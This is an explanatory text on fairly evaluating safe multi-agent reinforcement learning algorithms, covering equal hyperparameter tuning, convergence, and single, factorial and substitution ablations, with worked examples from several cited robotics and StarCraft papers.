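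Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for every algorithm and using the same rule to choose between them. For a safety test, the rule could be to choose the setting with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. The researcher then trains each algorithm with its chosen setting on new seeds, because the best trial may have been lucky.

New algorithms often get more tuning than their baselines. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained StarCraft teams to withstand attacks that override some of the agents' actions, which tests robustness but includes no safety cost. They tuned the attack settings used to train their method, WALL, but ran the competing methods with the parameters their developers had provided.

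WALL won 93.4% of battles under the attack introduced in its own paper, compared with 63.5% for the next best method. Tuning probably can't explain all of a gap this large, though WALL was also trained against that type of attack. Under an older attack, WALL won 93.6% and ROMANCE, a method trained against that attack, won 87.5%. Extra tuning could explain more of this smaller gap.

Zhao and colleagues instead tuned MAPPO-Lagrangian separately for different categories of task, because its performance depended heavily on the weight $\lambda$, and kept the settings of MACPO and their own algorithm the same across the MuJoCo tasks. The extra tuning makes their algorithm's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian more convincing. Papers should also report the number of tuning trials, since anyone who uses MAPPO-Lagrangian may have to repeat them.

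Some differences between algorithms don't appear in a list of settings. In SafeDiSTL and MAPPO, all the agents share one policy network, whereas Zheng and colleagues gave each agent its own network in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. A network shared by three similar robots learns from all three robots' experience, which could explain part of SafeDiSTL's lead.

When a baseline fails completely, raising its cost limit until the constraint has no effect can help show why. For example, MACPO never delivered the package in Zheng and colleagues' transport task. If it still failed with the higher limit, the problem would lie in how it learns the task rather than in the constraint.

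Du and colleagues ran a related check on their own algorithm, training it with cost limits of 1 and 6 per 100-step episode. The average cost per step settled around 0.01 and 0.06, which is good evidence that the limit controlled the team's behaviour.

### Equal training steps and training to convergence

Comparing algorithms after the same number of training steps shows which one learns more from a fixed amount of experience. This is the right comparison if experience is hard to collect, as it is for physical robots. If simulation is fast, a user may care more about the results after convergence, when further training no longer helps. The two comparisons can rank algorithms differently, as they did in the StarCraft results for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

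A convergence test needs the same stopping rule for every algorithm, such as no meaningful change in reward or cost over the last fifth of training. Checking reward alone isn't enough, because $\lambda$ may still be rising and the cost still falling. A simpler option is to report results at several training lengths, such as 5, 15 and 50 million steps.

Algorithms given the same number of simulation steps may still use different amounts of computation and information. Zheng and colleagues gave all the algorithms the same number of steps in each task, but only SafeDiSTL differentiates through the simulator to measure each agent's influence on the safety margin.

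Zheng and colleagues suggest that without a differentiable simulator, SafeDiSTL could estimate this influence by running extra simulations, which could take a lot of computation. The transport task has three robots with two action values each, and its episodes last 500 steps. Changing every value separately and simulating the rest of the episode each time would take about 750,000 extra steps for one episode. A fair comparison would have to count those steps. Even with a differentiable simulator, readers should know how long each algorithm took to train.

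### The 2024 ablation under the shelter rule

Liu and colleagues tested MHLRS without reward shaping, the extra training signal meant to encourage cooperation, and without temporal logic. These are the average rewards with the shelter rule in force:

| Version | Random layouts | Adversarial layouts |
|---|---|---|
| MHLRS | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Without reward shaping | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Without temporal logic | −0.58 | −0.83 |

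They conclude that reward shaping and temporal logic both play an important role. If the scores are plain sums over the ten tasks, the team completed about 0.1 fewer tasks on the random layouts and 0.3 fewer on the adversarial ones without reward shaping. Without temporal logic, it completed about 0.5 and 0.6 fewer, respectively.

The tables cover only three runs per layout and give no intervals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The other experiments strengthen the case for reward shaping, because removing it lowered the average on both types of layout in all three experiments, by 0.22 to 1.32 points. If shaping had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, all six would go in the same direction only one time in 32. However, the smallest difference, 0.22 points, was on random layouts with the shelter rule.

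The result for temporal logic is harder to interpret because the logic in MHLRS determines the reward, supplies the subgoals, tracks the remaining steps and expresses the night rule. Liu and colleagues don't explain what replaced these functions in the version without it. If they removed all of them, the score could be lower because the agents don't know what to do next, because they ignore nightfall, or both.

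Without the shelter rule, removing the logic reduced the number of tasks the team completed by between 1.5 and 3.3, a far larger drop than with the rule. If the logic mattered mainly for safety, we would expect the drop to be larger with the rule. The logic may therefore matter mostly as guidance for completing tasks, but this is weak evidence, since the full algorithm completed fewer tasks under the rule, which left less room for a drop.

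Two more versions would separate these functions. The first would keep the logic for the task but leave the night rule out of training, while the tester still counted nights spent outside. The second would keep the penalty for being outside at night but give no subgoals and reward only the finished task.

It is also unclear how reward shaping and temporal logic interact, because no version lacks both. They probably do interact, as the shaping term is calculated from values that depend on the reward, which the logic determines. If their effects simply added up, a version without either would score

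$$-0.58 - (0.51 - 0.29) = -0.80$$

on the random layouts and −1.38 on the adversarial ones. If it scored −0.58 and −0.83 instead, reward shaping would have no effect without the logic.

The maximum rewards are less reliable. These come from the main comparison and the ablation table:

| Result | Random layouts | Adversarial layouts |
|---|---|---|
| MHLRS, main comparison | 1.80 | 2.12 |
| MHLRS, ablation | 1.80 | 3.99 |
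| Without reward shaping | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Without temporal logic | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| FALCON, main comparison | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Removing reward shaping lowered the adversarial maximum by 1.64 if the correct value for MHLRS is 3.99, but raised it by 0.23 if the correct value is 2.12. The paper's text doesn't settle which value is correct. Liu and colleagues write that the maximum of MHLRS is close to 2 on both types of layout, which fits 2.12, but also that the version without shaping has a much lower maximum on the adversarial layouts, which fits 3.99.

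The version without temporal logic also has the same two maxima as FALCON, although their averages differ. In the other experiments their maxima are far apart, for example 7.15 and 1.71 on the sequential tasks with random layouts. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. These figures are from the November 2024 version of the paper, so it is worth checking whether a later version corrects them before citing them. The averages, which agree between the two tables, are a better basis for judging the ablation.

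### Testing two components together

An ablation that removes each component separately can't measure how they interact. A factorial ablation tests every combination. Suppose a warehouse team has a speed bonus, which rewards robots for fast progress, and a predictor, which estimates where the other robots will go. These invented results show the reward and the share of episodes with a violation:

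| | Without predictor | With predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Without speed bonus | Reward 40, violations 10% | Reward 45, violations 4% |
| With speed bonus | Reward 60, violations 22% | Reward 70, violations 8% |

Removing the speed bonus from the full algorithm lowers the reward from 70 to 45 but also halves the violation rate from 8% to 4%. A table of rewards alone would make the bonus look like the most valuable component. If the owner accepts violations in at most 5% of episodes, however, only the version with the predictor and no speed bonus is acceptable.

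The speed bonus increases reward by 25 points with the predictor and by 20 without it, an interaction of 5 points. It increases the violation rate by 4 percentage points with the predictor and by 12 without it, an interaction of −8 percentage points. The predictor therefore prevents most of the violations that the bonus would otherwise add. The researcher could discover this only by including the version with neither component.

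Testing every combination of components takes many training runs. Five components have 32 combinations, or 320 runs with ten seeds each. Interactions are also harder to estimate than differences between two combinations. If every combination has $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, but an interaction between two components involves four combinations and has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{4/n}$. Estimating the interaction equally precisely takes twice as many runs per combination. Researchers with a limited budget can test all combinations of only the components that seem likely to affect each other.

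### Eight rewards for an exploring robot

Calzolari and colleagues ran a factorial ablation with four exploration rewards, each with and without a penalty of −1 when the safety filter overrides a move. All eight designs give 100 points for exploring 98% of the area. The simplest exploration reward includes nothing else. Another adds a point for each newly discovered cell, and a third also subtracts half a point for each step that reveals nothing. The full design instead scores most steps that reveal nothing by how the robot's position relative to unexplored areas has changed.

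The eight policies were tested on 100 random maps. After 1,000 steps, the robot trained with the full design and the penalty had explored over 99% of the area, compared with only 6.7% for the robot trained with the simplest design and no penalty. The second robot got no reward until it had explored nearly everything, so it may never have received a reward to learn from.

Adding the penalty to the simplest design produced very uneven coverage, with an interquartile range of 70 percentage points. On some maps, the robot must therefore have explored far more than it did without the penalty. The penalty was intended for safety, but it seems to have helped with exploration when there was little other feedback. Testing the penalty only in the full design would not have revealed this effect.

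Policies trained with the penalty generally also needed fewer interventions from the filter. The filter was always on, so an intervention is an attempted infeasible move, not a collision. The results suggest that training with the penalty leads the robot to attempt fewer infeasible moves, but they don't show how often it would crash without the filter. Calzolari and colleagues also describe only one trained policy per design, so the results on the 100 maps don't show how much performance would vary between training runs.

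It is unclear exactly what the ablation removed. In the designs with a penalty, an overridden move gets −1 instead of the usual exploration reward. Suppose the replacement move reveals 12 new cells. If the researcher sets the penalty to 0, the robot gets 0 points, but if the researcher deletes the rule for overridden moves, it gets 12. Setting the penalty to 0 therefore still discourages bad moves, because the robot misses out on those 12 points.

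An ablation can also show that a component helps without showing why. Calzolari and colleagues explain that the full design promotes movement towards promising unexplored areas. It values each area at the number of unknown cells around it divided by its distance from the robot, and uses the highest value. When a step reveals nothing, the reward in the printed formula is the previous highest value minus the current one. If the robot moves from 5 m to 4 m away from an area with 20 unknown cells, the value rises from 4 to 5 and the robot gets −1, a penalty for the movement the formula is meant to encourage. The code may have the opposite sign, but if it doesn't, the improvement must have another cause.

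### Replacing a component

Deleting a component often changes several things at once, such as network size or reward scale. Replacing it with a substitute can keep these the same while removing the information that is supposed to make the component useful.

Lee and colleagues tested components of their attack by replacing them. The attack first disrupts one agent and then the teammates that respond to it. A planner chooses when to attack. Deleting the planner would leave nothing to decide the timing, so they replaced it with random timing and kept the total number of attacks the same. In another version, they attacked the nearest teammates instead of those whose behaviour was expected to change most.

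Lee and colleagues retrained WALL with each of two substitutes for its method of choosing attack times and targets. Both substitutes produced weaker attacks and less robust teams than the original, which is good evidence that the choice of time and targets matters. The ablation covered only the two battles where the methods differed most, so these choices may matter less in the other four.

The same approach would help with MHLRS. Its shaping term is usually negative, so it may work partly as a per-step penalty that encourages the agents to finish sooner. A researcher could replace the term with a constant equal to its average value. If the team did equally well, the benefit would come from the per-step penalty rather than from better cooperation.

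### An ablation that measures safety

Zheng and colleagues provide a recent example from safe multi-agent learning. SafeDiSTL divides the team's cost according to each agent's influence on the safety margin. Deleting this component entirely could leave the agents with no cost to learn from, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with an equal split. If the team's cost at one step is $\Delta c$ and there are $N$ agents, agent $i$ receives

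$$\tilde{c}_i = N\, w_i\, \Delta c,$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Setting every weight to $1/N$ gives each agent $\Delta c$. The team's average cost and its timing stay the same, so only the division between agents changes. These are the results over six training runs:

| Task | Division of cost | Reached the goal | No violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, 2 obstacles | Equal | 0.7% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
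| Package, 2 obstacles | By influence | 23.8% | 55.4% | 16.2% |
| Package, 3 obstacles | Equal | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| Package, 3 obstacles | By influence | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| Keeping in contact | Equal | 54.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Keeping in contact | By influence | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |

In the package task with three obstacles, dividing cost among the robots by influence rather than equally helped them reach the goal but made violations far more common. The equal split was safer only because the package did not move. When the robots had to stay in radio contact, dividing cost by influence improved both success and safety.

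In the traffic task, the equal split completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL. This difference is about 2.6 standard errors, while the difference in time above the vehicle limit was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting cost by influence therefore seems unnecessary in this task and may reduce traffic flow.

These results don't show that SafeDiSTL identifies the right agents, because any unequal split might help break the deadlock between the robots in the package task. Shuffling the calculated weights among the robots at each step would test this, because the split would be just as unequal but would no longer depend on which robot had the most influence.

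Zheng and colleagues also varied two other choices for the equal split. One was whether to charge for every violating step or only when a violation gets deeper than before. The other was whether to update $\lambda$ with a fixed step size or with Adam, a method that adapts the step size. These are the shares of episodes without a violation when the robots had to stay in contact:

| Cost | Fixed step size | Adam |
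|---|---|---|
| Only when a violation gets deeper | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Every violating step | 90.4% | 12.0% |

Changing to Adam made little difference with the first cost but a huge difference with the second, so calling Adam harmless or harmful would be misleading without naming the cost. The ablation has no version that divides the cost by influence and applies it at every violating step, so it can't show whether SafeDiSTL's cost is the best one for its method.

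### Retuning after a removal

A reduced algorithm may do badly because it still has settings chosen for the full one. With the equal split, the package teams had few violations but almost never reached the goal, which suggests that the cost had too much weight. Zheng and colleagues don't mention retuning when they describe the ablation. A lower $\lambda$ or a higher cost limit might have let the package move, so the benefit of dividing cost by influence could be smaller than it appears in the table.

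In a fair test, the reduced version gets the same number of tuning trials as the full one and the same rule for choosing settings. For safe learning, tuning both to similar violation rates before comparing rewards is also useful. In the invented warehouse example, the full algorithm earned 70 with violations in 8% of episodes, while the version without the speed bonus earned 45 with violations in 4%. Suppose a stronger penalty lowers the full algorithm's violation rate to 4% and its reward to 52. The speed bonus then adds 7 points of reward at the same violation rate, compared with 25 points before the adjustment.

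The result without retuning is still useful to someone who plans to switch off a component and retrain with the same settings. Zhao and colleagues found, for example, that removing the upper bound on their cost weight reduced the average reward by only 6.7%. The retuned result is much stronger evidence for a claim that an algorithm needs a component.
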